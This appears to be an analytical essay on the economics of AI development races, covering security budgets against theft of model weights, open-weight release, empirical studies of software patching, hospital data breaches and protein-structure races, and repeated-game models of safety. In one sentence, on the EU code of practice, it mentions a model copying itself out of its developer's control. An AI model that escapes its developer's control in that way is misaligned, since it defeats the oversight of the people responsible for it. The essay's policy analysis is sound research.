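The size of the prize doesn't appear in either formula. Doubling it doubles both the gain from speed and the loss from theft, so the division of the budget stays the same. A bigger prize increases security only if it attracts more determined thieves, as it does in Chen and colleagues' model. If it raised m from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, security against a rival would rise from 17 to 50 percent of the budget.

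Racing labs may also choose less security than would be best for them jointly. With m at 0.5 and an outside thief, the winner loses a third of the prize, so each lab, with an even chance of winning, expects a third of the original prize. If both spent 80 percent on security, their chances would stay even and the winner would lose only a tenth, so each would expect 45 percent. But either lab could then win more often by moving money from security to speed, so neither would keep to this on its own. A common rule would help them both, and the European Union has one somewhat like this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models from theft. The accompanying code of practice also covers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.

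When the rival is the thief, a security rule would not raise the labs' joint profit, because theft only moves the prize from one lab to the other. Equally matched labs each expect half the prize at any common level of security.

In launch competition, customers may pay for security directly. A bank that sends its records through an AI system wants to know that nobody can break in. Suppose a lab's sales rise with

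xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ

where a measures how much customers care about getting a better product sooner, and b measures how much they care about security. The lab does best by spending b/(a + b) of its budget on security, even if nobody ever steals a model. With a at 3 and b at 1, that is 25 percent, whereas equal labs in the milestone race spend nothing when outsiders would take 30 percent of the prize. The result depends on customers being able to judge security, and they may care about their own data without caring whether someone steals the weights.

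The example assumes that the labs lose nothing from delay, but a lab that discounted future money, or feared a third competitor, would put more into speed. The example also leaves out harm to outsiders. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the safeguards from stolen weights and redistribute the model widely. Most of the victims would be outside the lab, so the public would want more security than the formulas give. The labs also don't choose how much effort to put into safety, which would compete for the same budget.

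In the example, protection grows smoothly with spending, but RAND's security levels suggest that it comes in steps. A developer that moves from level 2 to level 3 may keep out criminals but still lose its weights to a determined state. If that state is the only thief that matters, spending that falls short of level 4 or 5 may add very little protection.

A real thief would also react to the defenses. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker sees how much the defender has invested before deciding how hard to look for a flaw. An attack may not be worthwhile if the defender will probably find the flaw first or repair it soon after a break-in, so security can discourage attempts. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), stronger defenses can instead encourage the attacker to invest more in AI. The attacker's AI works partly by wearing down defenses, so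 each extra unit of it achieves more when there is more defense to wear down. Both effects could occur at once if strong security deters casual thieves but leads a few rich ones to invest more.

### A longer lead or a bigger prize

Researchers disagree about whether better security makes a race safer. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that people who care about AI safety should oppose espionage even if they have no preference between the lab that loses a secret and the lab that gains it, because spying shrinks the leader's lead and makes competitors more hostile. Both changes lead to less caution in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's safety is limited to D/e, its lead divided by the level of hostility. *AI Security Priorities* also predicts that stolen weights would make race dynamics worse.

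The counterargument is that secure weights would make competitors hurry more, because winning is more valuable and losing is worse when the loser can't copy the winner. This is consistent with Reinganum's patent model.

A standard contest shows how strong this effect could be. Two sides choose how much to spend on racing, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that the classic patent race has the same strategic structure when firms are patient. If one side spends x, the other spends y and the prize is V, an extra dollar raises the first side's expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)². In equilibrium that extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar, and when x and y are equal this gives

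x = V / 4

Each side therefore spends a quarter of the prize, where V is the difference between winning and losing. Theft changes that difference. With a prize of 100, the results are:

| Who can steal | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each side spends | Each side's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| An outsider takes 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The loser takes 20 | 80 | 20 | 15 | 35 |

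If the two sides could previously steal from each other, perfect security on both sides raises what each spends on the race from 15 to 25 and lowers its expected net gain from 35 to 25. If only one side secures its systems, both spend 20, and the secure side expects a net gain of 40 while the exposed side expects 20. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by securing its systems whatever the other does. Its expected net gain rises from 35 to 40 if the other side is exposed, and from 20 to 25 if the other side is secure.

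The contest model treats spending as pure waste and leaves out safety. Whether the extra effort is dangerous depends on where it comes from, such as whether a developer moves faster by hiring more engineers or by canceling tests.

Both sides of the dispute can be right about the mechanism they describe. Security lengthens the lead, but it also raises what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which is how much worse it is to finish second than first. In their model, the leader becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than its enmity. If security doubled the lead and raised enmity by half, the leader could increase its safety by a third. If it raised the lead by half and doubled enmity, the leader would have to cut its safety by a quarter.

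The effect on the prize may be small at present. Developers build expensive models even though they can hardly be relying on perfect security, given what RAND thinks it would take to stop a capable state. They earn money from a model while it is ahead, and a thief with few chips can't serve their customers. The effect could be larger for governments, which care about who holds a military advantage in the long run.

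A country can also learn by spying how far behind its rival it is. Without that knowledge, it may assume the worst, as American officials did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. But this benefit does not justify weak security in general, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that accurate information can make evenly matched rivals cut safety when the race is decisive. Countries may also be able to inform a rival without letting it steal anything. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware built to guard model weights could let countries check each other's promises about where a model is and who can use it.

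### Early and late security

Another reply is that strong security will probably arrive whatever developers do, because a government is unlikely to leave a system of great military value unprotected once it understands what the system can do. If so, the prize will become exclusive anyway, but a developer can still influence whether a rival steals something important before then.

Suppose a leader could get from its current model to the milestone in 6 months. Its rival, which has fewer chips, would need a year to build an equivalent model and then another 10 months to reach the milestone. The leader has 16 months to spare for safety work if its current model is secure, but only 4 if the rival steals it today.

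Suppose the theft alarms the leader's government, which then locks down every later model. The leader still has a lead of only 4 months, but the two sides are now racing for a prize that the loser can't copy. This is worse than early security, which makes the prize just as exclusive but preserves a longer lead. Late security may also be worse than no security, which leaves the same short lead but a smaller difference between winning and losing.

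The argument is plausible but assumes that strong security is both inevitable and achievable. If a capable state could always break in, early spending would gain less time than the example suggests. A rival that knows it can't steal the finished system may also start racing sooner, which would use up some of the 16 months.

In another version of Chen and colleagues' model, the spy can break in only once and chooses when. If it goes in too early, there is nothing to steal, and if it waits too long, the product is already on sale, so it picks a random time within a middle period. The innovator slows its research during that period and works at full speed before and after it. In their numerical example, the threat delays the research without changing how much the innovator eventually learns. For an AI developer, this suggests that protection is worth most between a breakthrough and its use,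 which may be a fairly short time.

A developer can't buy that protection at short notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years to set up, and they advise anyone who may need level 4 or 5 to begin planning now. A developer that waits for proof that its model is worth stealing will probably start too late. But early spending is harder to justify to investors, because it slows the company down while the danger is still hypothetical.

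Export controls may lead countries to attempt theft sooner. American University's *Blocking exports and raising tariffs is a bad defense against cyber espionage* (2025) argues that countries work harder to steal technology that they can no longer buy. It cites South Africa, which covertly obtained nuclear weapons technology while under sanctions in the 1980s, and Israel, which covertly sought military technology during the arms embargoes of the 1960s. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and both countries might have tried espionage anyway. But if the argument is right, a government that plans to restrict chip sales should expect more attempts to steal its developers' model weights, and should improve the developers' security before the restrictions begin.

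Even perfect security protects a lead only temporarily. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and finds that the cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling after someone demonstrates it, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Measures that make a capability more expensive to acquire therefore delay its spread for a limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to build defenses against particular harms, for instance by controlling the materials needed to turn AI advice into a weapon. Similarly, a leader that protects its weights gains months that make the race safer only if it uses some of them for safety work.

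### Giving the model away

Some developers publish their weights instead of guarding them. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when this would help a developer that cares only about its position in a race. Outsiders improve an open model and may want to work for the developer that released it, so that developer makes faster progress. Its competitors also speed up because they can use the model.

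Each developer's payoff in the model is its own progress minus that of its best competitor. A developer therefore gains by opening its AI model if the help it gets from outsiders is greater than the boost it gives to whichever competitor ends up strongest.

Suppose three developers have progress levels of 10, 8 and 4. If the leader opens its model, gaining 1 and giving the second-place developer 2, its lead shrinks from 2 to 1, so it should keep the model closed. The last-place developer has less reason to keep its model closed. If opening it gives that developer 1 and the leader only 0.5, the gap between them falls from 6 to 5.5. The last-place developer can ignore any help it gives the second-place developer, as long as that developer doesn't overtake the leader.

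This fits the budget example, in which the follower also spends less on security. A developer that would lose little from theft would also lose little from publication. But the payoff in Mladenovic and colleagues' model is odd for a race with a single winner, because it rewards the last developer for being 5.5 behind instead of 6, although that developer would lose either way. In a strict milestone race, it would gain from openness only if that gave it a real chance of finishing first. A laggard that sells products has a better reason to care about small improvements, because they can bring it customers.

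Developers can also open their work partially, as Mladenovic and colleagues allow, for example by publishing only the weights. A company that did this could still guard its training methods, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of those methods.

If only the laggards published their work, the race would not slow as it does under Gan's complete openness. The leader could use what they published while keeping its own work secret, and the prize for finishing first would be as exclusive as before.

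## Evidence from software, hospitals and structural biology

The models described so far depend on assumed payoffs, and nobody has yet seen how a race to AGI ends. But economists have measured how competition affects security and careful work in other fields. Software vendors and hospitals compete for customers, as AI companies do when they launch products. Structural biologists compete to be first to work out a protein's shape, which is closer to a milestone race.

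### Who patches faster

A patch is an update that repairs a flaw in released software. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examines whether vendors release patches sooner when they have more rivals. Several vendors often share a flaw, for instance because they built on the same code, and the number that share it varies from flaw to flaw. Arora and colleagues used this variation to estimate how competition affects the time a vendor takes to release a patch. They had assembled the data for an earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005).

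A study of software vendors found that they patch a flaw faster when direct rivals share it, and also when the other affected vendors sell in different markets. The second effect can't come from competition for customers. It more likely arises because attackers can study the first patch to learn what was wrong, which puts the customers of every slower vendor at risk. A direct rival adds to this pressure because customers can switch to it.

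A flaw that many vendors share may also get more publicity, which would push them to patch it faster even if they didn't compete. Time to patch measures only how quickly a vendor responds to a known flaw. A vendor could rush out a product with many flaws and still do well on this measure by fixing each one quickly.

Competition doesn't speed up patching everywhere. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied patches released between 2009 and 2018 for web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. It found that vendors patched faster when a few of them held more of the market. One possible reason is that a patch costs about the same to write however many people use the browser, so it is worth more to a vendor with a large share.

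### Hospitals and patient data

*Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) compares 380 local hospital markets in the United States. It counts about 200 data breaches reported between 2006 and 2011 and treats more breaches as a sign of worse protection. It measures competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly, 2,500 for four hospitals with equal shares and 2,000 for five.

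Hospitals in less competitive markets had fewer data breaches. This surprised the researchers, who had expected competition to improve protection, or at least had no firm reason to expect the opposite. A 100-point rise in the concentration index, meaning less competition, was associated with about 5 percent fewer breaches. At that rate, a market that went from five hospitals with equal shares to four would have about 23 percent fewer. The estimate controls for the number of hospital beds, population, income and how long the state had required hospitals to disclose breaches.

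Part of this difference could come from counting breaches by market, because a market with five hospitals has more organizations that can report a breach than a market with four. If each hospital ran the same risk, going from five to four would cut breaches by 20 percent without any hospital improving its security. That figure probably overstates the problem, because larger hospitals were more likely to report a breach. Still, the result weakens when Gaynor and colleagues analyze hospitals individually. All six versions of that analysis find an effect in the same direction, but only the simplest version's result is statistically significant.

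The study also compares different places instead of following the same market as competition changed, so cities with many hospitals may differ from small towns in ways the controls miss. It covers only breaches that somebody noticed and reported. Most of the markets were highly concentrated, with an average concentration index of about 4,000, so the study provides little evidence about markets with many small competitors.

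Gaynor and colleagues suggest that competing hospitals move money from data protection to things patients notice. In their data, hospitals in more competitive markets were more likely to train new doctors and to be affiliated with a medical school. This fits the explanation, although medical schools also tend to be in big cities, which have more hospitals anyway. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) found that a breach was associated with a 64 percent increase in a hospital's annual advertising spending. Patients notice advertising too, but it does not protect those whose data has already leaked.

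### What customers can see and who pays

The software and hospital results may differ because customers can observe a patch more easily than good data protection. A company that buys software can see when a vendor fixed a known flaw and whether rival vendors fixed it sooner, but a patient choosing a hospital can't tell whether it encrypts its records. If customers reward only what they can see, competition should improve patching and may draw money away from prevention.

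Who bears the loss also matters. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

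Hospitals bear part of the harm from a data breach. Patients suffer when a thief uses their records, but hospitals can face fines and lawsuits. Five California hospitals paid $675,000 in fines in 2010, and Stanford Hospital faced a $20 million lawsuit after a contractor's actions exposed 20,000 records. A hospital that expects to pay only occasionally may still choose to spend money on attracting patients rather than on security.

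These explanations are plausible, but the studies don't test them against each other. The studies also measure competition differently. Arora and colleagues count the vendors that share a flaw, while Gaynor and colleagues use market shares. Jo's browser study uses market concentration too, and its result is closer to the hospital result even though it measures patching. The results could therefore differ partly because of how competition is measured.

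### Shipping first and securing later

Anderson also explains why a software company might neglect security before a product's release. Software often has strong network effects, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. These conditions favor a few dominant companies, so companies benefit from entering the market early. Anderson argues that the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is therefore rational in many such markets.

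Security can also make a platform less attractive to the outside programmers who write applications for it. A vendor trying to win a market needs those programmers, so it has a reason to leave out protections that would make their work harder. Once the vendor has won and its customers are locked in, it can add those protections.

Anderson argues from economic theory, using examples such as Microsoft Windows, and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The argument is compatible with Arora and colleagues' findings, because the same vendor could release a flawed product early to win customers and then patch it quickly to keep them.

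Patching quickly is a poor substitute for building a secure product. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only about a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would take ten times as much testing.) The defender's real odds are better, because only some bugs matter for security and one repair may remove many of them, but the attacker still needs to find only one that the defender missed.

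For AI, the argument applies best to flaws that a company can repair after launch, such as a way of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules. It applies less well to the theft of model weights, because fixing the security hole later doesn't get the stolen weights back. A developer that understands this has a reason to secure its weights early that an ordinary software vendor lacks. The incentive to launch early also depends on a lasting first-mover advantage, as it does in Choi and colleagues' model. The turnover among leading AI models suggests that this advantage may be smaller than it was for Windows.

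### Racing to solve a protein

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of structural biology, provides the best evidence on a race to a fixed result. Structural biologists work out how the atoms in a protein are arranged. They grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and refining the model take time, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit.

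In Hill and Stein's theoretical model, two scientists may be working on the same protein without knowing how far the other has got. A scientist who works on it for time m expects

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

where r is the discount rate, P is the protein's scientific importance, Q(m) is the quality of the work and π is the chance of finishing first. The first team gets a share θ₁ of the project's value and the second gets a smaller share, θ₂.

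Suppose another month of work would raise quality by 3 percent but cut a scientist's chance of being first from 50 to 45 percent. If second place earns 80 percent as much credit as first, her expected credit falls by only about 1 percent, so she should keep working. If second place earns 20 percent as much, it falls by nearly 7 percent and she should publish now. (The example leaves out discounting.)

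Doubling P wouldn't change this decision, because it would double both what she gains by waiting and what she loses. But it would attract more effort from other scientists, which would make a rival more likely. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will do their hastiest work on the most important proteins.

They tested this with 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit their results. They kept only the first structure of each protein. To estimate importance, they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using facts known before anyone solved it, such as the type of protein and how much scientists had already written about it.

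They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited its own version when the first became public. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the months or years spent growing crystals. For quality, they combined three technical scores:

- The resolution of the X-ray data, which is similar to the sharpness of a photograph.
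- How well the finished model fits data that the scientist had set aside.
- How many parts of the protein bend at unlikely angles.

The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them. This is a big advantage over most studies of competition, in which quality is hard to separate from popularity.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The important ones were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race, though the chance was still only about 10 percent. Scientists finished the structures of important proteins two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Even the same lead researcher did worse work on important proteins, so the result doesn't simply reflect careless scientists choosing famous problems.

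### Scientists who care less about being first

Important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower the quality of their structures even without a race. Hill and Stein got similar results after controlling for protein size, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. They therefore looked for scientists who worked on important proteins but had less reason to hurry.

Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they have less to gain from being first. If important proteins are simply harder, these groups should also do worse on them, and by about as much. The table shows how work on important proteins differed from work on less important ones in each group:

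| | Other scientists | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | Nearly 2 months longer | Over 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | About 0.7 lower | About 0.3 lower | About 0.4 |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because genomics groups may care a little about being first, in which case competition also causes some of their decline in quality.

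The comparison assumes that importance is equally related to hidden difficulty in both groups, which may not hold because genomics groups tend to choose smaller and less studied proteins. The time between data and deposit is also an imperfect measure of speed, and a short time isn't a reliable sign of careless work. At every level of importance, genomics groups deposit structures about a year sooner than other scientists, mostly because they often don't write a paper, and their work is no worse for it.

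Structures in observed races were finished about five months sooner than others but were of almost the same quality, which seems to conflict with the idea that racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the risk of a rival, which they judge before they know whether one exists, so observed races are an imprecise measure of the pressure they felt. Hill and Stein therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical value, with other proteins. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures took about two months less work and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. The comparison is valid only if there is no other reason for the structures of human proteins to differ in quality. Hill and Stein found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler.

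In one experiment, 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. Those who read that they were very likely to have a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was very unlikely. The first group also planned 3.4 percent fewer quality checks overall, and 5 to 10 percent fewer of the more substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. These reductions are small next to the one-third cut in time, so scientists may hurry mainly by working harder or dropping other projects.

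A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found broadly similar responses across several fields. Hill and Stein contacted nearly 100,000 people, so the response rate was low, and what scientists say they would do may differ from what they do. But the experiment randomly assigned the level of competition, unlike the archive data, and both kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

### What carries over to AI

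Hill and Stein's results should hold in other fields where competitors agree on which goals are valuable, coming second carries a penalty, and quality improves with steady work. AI developers seem to meet the first condition, since several of them are openly trying to automate AI research. The penalty for coming second depends on how exclusive the prize is. The third condition is the most doubtful for safety, because another month of testing may reveal a dangerous fault or nothing, and nobody has a measure of AI safety as objective as the resolution of a protein structure.

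The protein evidence makes it more plausible that racing lowers safety effort even when coming second is far from ruinous. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish it. If scientists rush for a partly shared prize, developers might rush more for a mostly exclusive one. However, a developer would also lose far more than a scientist if its work went wrong.

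The hospital study is most relevant to the security of customer data. Customers can't easily inspect how an AI company protects their records, so competition might weaken that protection. Theft of model weights is different because it directly harms the developer, whereas theft of medical records mainly harms patients. Gaynor and colleagues suggest requiring hospitals to meet a certified minimum standard instead of only punishing them after a breach. A similar rule for AI companies would help where customers can't judge security.

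None of these studies measures how a race affects spending to prevent theft by a rival. Structural biology offers a hint. Its scientists used to delay sharing their data so that competitors couldn't use it, until journals began requiring them to deposit it. Competition therefore made them more secretive as well as hastier. But keeping data private takes a scientist very little effort, while protecting model weights from a capable state would slow down a whole company.

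The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of these settings combines a single decisive prize with a disaster that all the competitors share. A breach at one hospital doesn't destroy the others, and a poor protein structure doesn't end other researchers' careers. In structural biology, later teams also made up about three-quarters of the quality that Hill and Stein think was lost to competition. Those repairs have cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, but similar repairs would be impossible after a permanent AI disaster.

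It isn't clear whether the risk of a shared disaster would make AI developers more or less careful than structural biologists. A biologist who comes second gets credit for her own work however careless the winner was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the loser's payoff depends on the winner's safety, so when a rival becomes more reckless, coming second is worth less and a developer has more reason to cut its own precautions to win. Structural biologists don't face this pressure, so their behavior could understate the danger. It could also overstate it, because a reckless developer might ruin itself and so has more reason to be careful than a biologist, who risks at most a flawed structure.

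The size of the effects doesn't carry over to AI either. A fall of 0.4 standard deviations in the average quality of thousands of structures can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe depends on rare failures rather than typical ones. The data also don't show how competitors would behave if they met repeatedly and could punish one another for carelessness. A laboratory game makes that easier to study.

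## A race of many rounds, in theory and in the laboratory

Hill and Stein treat each protein as a separate contest. AI developers release new models every few months, so they face the same rivals repeatedly and can see some of what those rivals did last time. Fear of retaliation may therefore keep a developer careful.

Suppose two developers decide, round after round, whether to take full precautions or cheat by cutting them. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cheat. A developer that cheats alone gets 5, and its careful rival gets nothing. If they played only one round, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would cheat.

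Repetition gives each developer something to lose. Suppose both stay careful until one of them cheats, and both cheat from then on. The cheater gains 2 at once, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If w is the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one, staying careful is worth 3/(1 − w) in total, and cheating is worth 5 now plus w/(1 − w) later. Care is at least as good as cheating when

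3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. Mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, whatever the weight, because a developer that is careful alone gets nothing. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible, but two developers that expect the worst of each other can still end up cheating forever.

### How soon the race might end

The weight developers place on the next round depends on how patient they are and how likely that round is to happen. Suppose they value a payoff in the next round, if the race continues, at 95 percent of the same payoff now, and the race has a chance q of ending after each round. The weight is then 0.95(1 − q), and developers can sustain care only if q is below about 47 percent.

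That sounds easy to satisfy, but the calculation assumes that rivals notice cheating immediately and never forgive it, and that the cheater gains only a better payoff in that round. The table changes these assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Weight needed on the next round | Highest chance of ending per round |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals notice at once and never forgive | 0.50 | 47% |
| Rivals only copy the cheater's last move | 0.67 | 30% |
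| Rivals notice after three rounds | 0.79 | 16% |
| Cheating alone is worth 21 instead of 5 | 0.90 | 5% |

The last row represents a milestone in a simple way. If being the only one to cheat for one round raised a developer's chance of winning a prize of 160 by ten percentage points, cheating would be worth an extra 16. A decisive milestone therefore makes restraint harder both by shortening the race and by making cheating more tempting. If a single round of cheating wins the race outright, rivals never get a chance to punish it.

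Security can make delayed detection worse, because a developer that keeps outsiders away from its models and research also makes it harder for rivals to see whether it is still doing its safety tests. Countries or companies that rely on mutual restraint would need a way to check each other's precautions without exposing what the security protects.

If both developers know which round is the last, they cheat in every round. Suppose they know the race will have ten rounds. In the tenth, nobody can punish cheating later, so both cheat. In the ninth, both expect cheating in the tenth whatever they do, so they have no reason to hold back in that round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each developer ends up with 10 instead of 30.

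A race to AGI has no announced last round, which helps sustain restraint. But a known date after which the race is always more than 47 percent likely to end in each round would have the same effect as an announced last round. Both developers would expect cheating after that date, and restraint would unravel backwards from there. Two developers that agreed they were about to automate AI research might be in this position. If they disagreed about how close they were, restraint might last longer.

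### A prize at the end and income along the way

The simple repeated game starts afresh every round, but in a real race, a developer that gains ground by cutting precautions keeps it in the next round. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this accumulated progress in its model. The earlier example used this model: the first team to finish wins a prize B, and in each round the teams divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed.

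A careful team needs W rounds to reach the milestone. A reckless team works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds, and it avoids the cost c of taking precautions each round. Teams that finish together share the prize. A team that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it ignores them only half the time, the probability is p/2.

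Suppose first that the prize matters far more than the market. With B at 10,000, W at 100, s at 1.5 and p at 60 percent, two careful teams finish together after 100 rounds and share the prize, which comes to 50 per round each. A reckless team finishes in about 67 rounds. If its rival is careful, it wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round, but keeps it only 40 percent of the time. Leaving out the small market income, each team can expect per round:

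| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 50 | 0 |
| Reckless team | 60 | 30 |

The two teams would do better if both were careful, since each would get 50 instead of 30. In general, two careful teams get B/(2W) each, and two reckless teams get (1 − p)sB/(2W). Mutual care is better when 1 > (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s

which is 33 percent when s is 1.5.

Han and colleagues then ask which behavior would spread if teams tended to imitate whichever team was doing better. In a large population, this depends on how each behavior does on average against an equal mix of careful and reckless rivals. A careful team gets B/(2W) from a careful rival and almost nothing from a reckless one. A reckless team gets (1 − p)sB/W from a careful rival and half as much from a reckless one. Care is therefore more likely to take over when 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

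p > 1 − 1/(3s)

which is 78 percent when s is 1.5.

If the probability of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, both teams would do better if both were careful, but recklessness spreads. In the example, a careful team averages 25 against the mix of rivals and a reckless one averages 45. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed in this middle region. Above 78 percent, teams learn to be careful without a rule. Below 33 percent, recklessness is better in the model even for the two teams together, because both get the prize sooner.

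The middle region contains two different games. Up to a risk of about 67 percent, a team does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67 and 78 percent, the game is a stag hunt. At 70 percent, a reckless team would get a payoff of 45 against a careful rival, less than the 50 it would get by being careful. Two teams that trusted each other could then both stay careful, but recklessness still spreads by imitation because a careful team loses everything if its rival is reckless.

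Greater speed raises both thresholds. If ignoring precautions tripled a team's speed, mutual care would be better for the teams only above 67 percent and would spread only above 89 percent.

These thresholds depend on measuring payoffs per round. Finishing in two-thirds of the time makes the prize worth 50 percent more, even when both teams finish together. That makes sense if the winner can start another race straight away. If the teams cared only about their eventual total payoff, they would gain nothing by both hurrying, and at any risk above zero they would do better if both took care. The second threshold would then be 67 percent, whatever the speed advantage.

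The model also includes only the teams' own payoffs. By that measure, recklessness is the better choice at a 30 percent chance of disaster, but few people outside the teams would agree if the disaster could harm them too. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that wipe out a careful rival's earnings. When the prize far outweighs other earnings, this leaves both thresholds unchanged, because a careful team that loses the race has almost no earnings to wipe out.

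### Why retaliation comes too late

Han and colleagues include a third kind of team, which is careful in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This strategy is good at sustaining cooperation in ordinary repeated games, but in the milestone race it does no better than always being careful.

Suppose a copying team meets a reckless one. After the first round, the reckless team has advanced 1.5 steps and the copying team 1. The copying team then turns reckless too, so both move at the same speed, and the original reckless team stays half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The retaliation only slightly reduces the winner's market income. Copying therefore has the same 78 percent threshold as unconditional care.

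Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, point out that this is the opposite of what usually happens in repeated dilemmas. In their version, the race ends at random after an average of W rounds, and the thresholds are the same. If W is 100, the chance of ending after each round is only 1 percent. By the simple calculation above, this should leave plenty of room for restraint, but a long race is not enough when one early round of cheating can decide who gets the prize.

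Retaliation works better if it can remove a reckless team's lead. In the 2020 model, a careful team can slow a reckless rival, but doing so also slows the careful team. If the two slowdowns are equal and large enough to stop both teams, care spreads whenever the risk is above 33 percent, which is exactly when the teams are better off if both are careful. Han and colleagues suggest that a team could slow a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it.

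They also mention that a team might use cyberattacks for selfish reasons. If careful developers instead used sabotage to punish reckless ones, a reckless developer could escape punishment by investing in security. The same investment would protect a careful developer from a rival that only wanted to get ahead. Whether security encourages restraint therefore depends on who would be attacking whom. In the model, sanctions can also slow teams down even when the risk is low enough for both to benefit from speed. Rewards that help careful teams move faster avoid this problem.

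More competitors make the dilemma worse. With N teams, care spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N))

With s at 1.5, this threshold rises from 78 percent for two teams to 88 percent for three and 94 percent for five, while the point at which care becomes better for everyone stays at 33 percent. The threshold rises because one reckless team is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. In Polborn's 2025 model, by contrast, extra rivals make developers more careful, partly because having a slightly stronger system is then less likely to decide who wins. In Han and colleagues' model, speed always decides the winner, however many rivals there are.

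The results so far also assume that any team may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the teams on networks instead. Recklessness becomes much less common when a few teams have many connections and most have few, but hardly changes when every team has the same number of neighbors. This suggests that a regulator could reduce recklessness a lot by influencing a few well-connected companies. But the simulations use at least 100 teams, so the result may not apply well to a race among three or four leading developers.

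### When market income matters more

Now suppose the milestone is so far away that the teams care mainly about market income. In Han and colleagues' example of a million rounds, the prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, while the market is worth 4. Precautions cost 1 per round. Two careful teams get 1 each per round, and two reckless ones get 2 each as long as they avoid a disaster.

The table compares the risks above which care pays or spreads in each kind of race, when reckless teams work 1.5 times as fast and nobody ever catches them:

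| | Prize dominates | Market dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Care is better for both teams together | 33% | 50% |
| Teams that are always careful spread | 78% | 64% |
| Teams that start careful and then copy spread | 78% | 25% |

Copying makes a big difference when the market dominates. A copying team that meets a reckless one loses some sales in the first round but splits the market evenly afterward. It never stays far behind, because a small head start can't secure a prize. When two copying teams meet, both stay careful throughout. These results are the model's clearest reason to expect repeated competition to support safety better among companies selling products than among companies racing to a milestone.

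The 25 percent figure is too favorable to copying, because the formulas behind it assign no risk of disaster to a copying team that retaliates, even though that team ignores precautions in every round but the first. If a disaster at its reckless rival also ruins the copying team, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and copying teams spread exactly when care is better for both teams.

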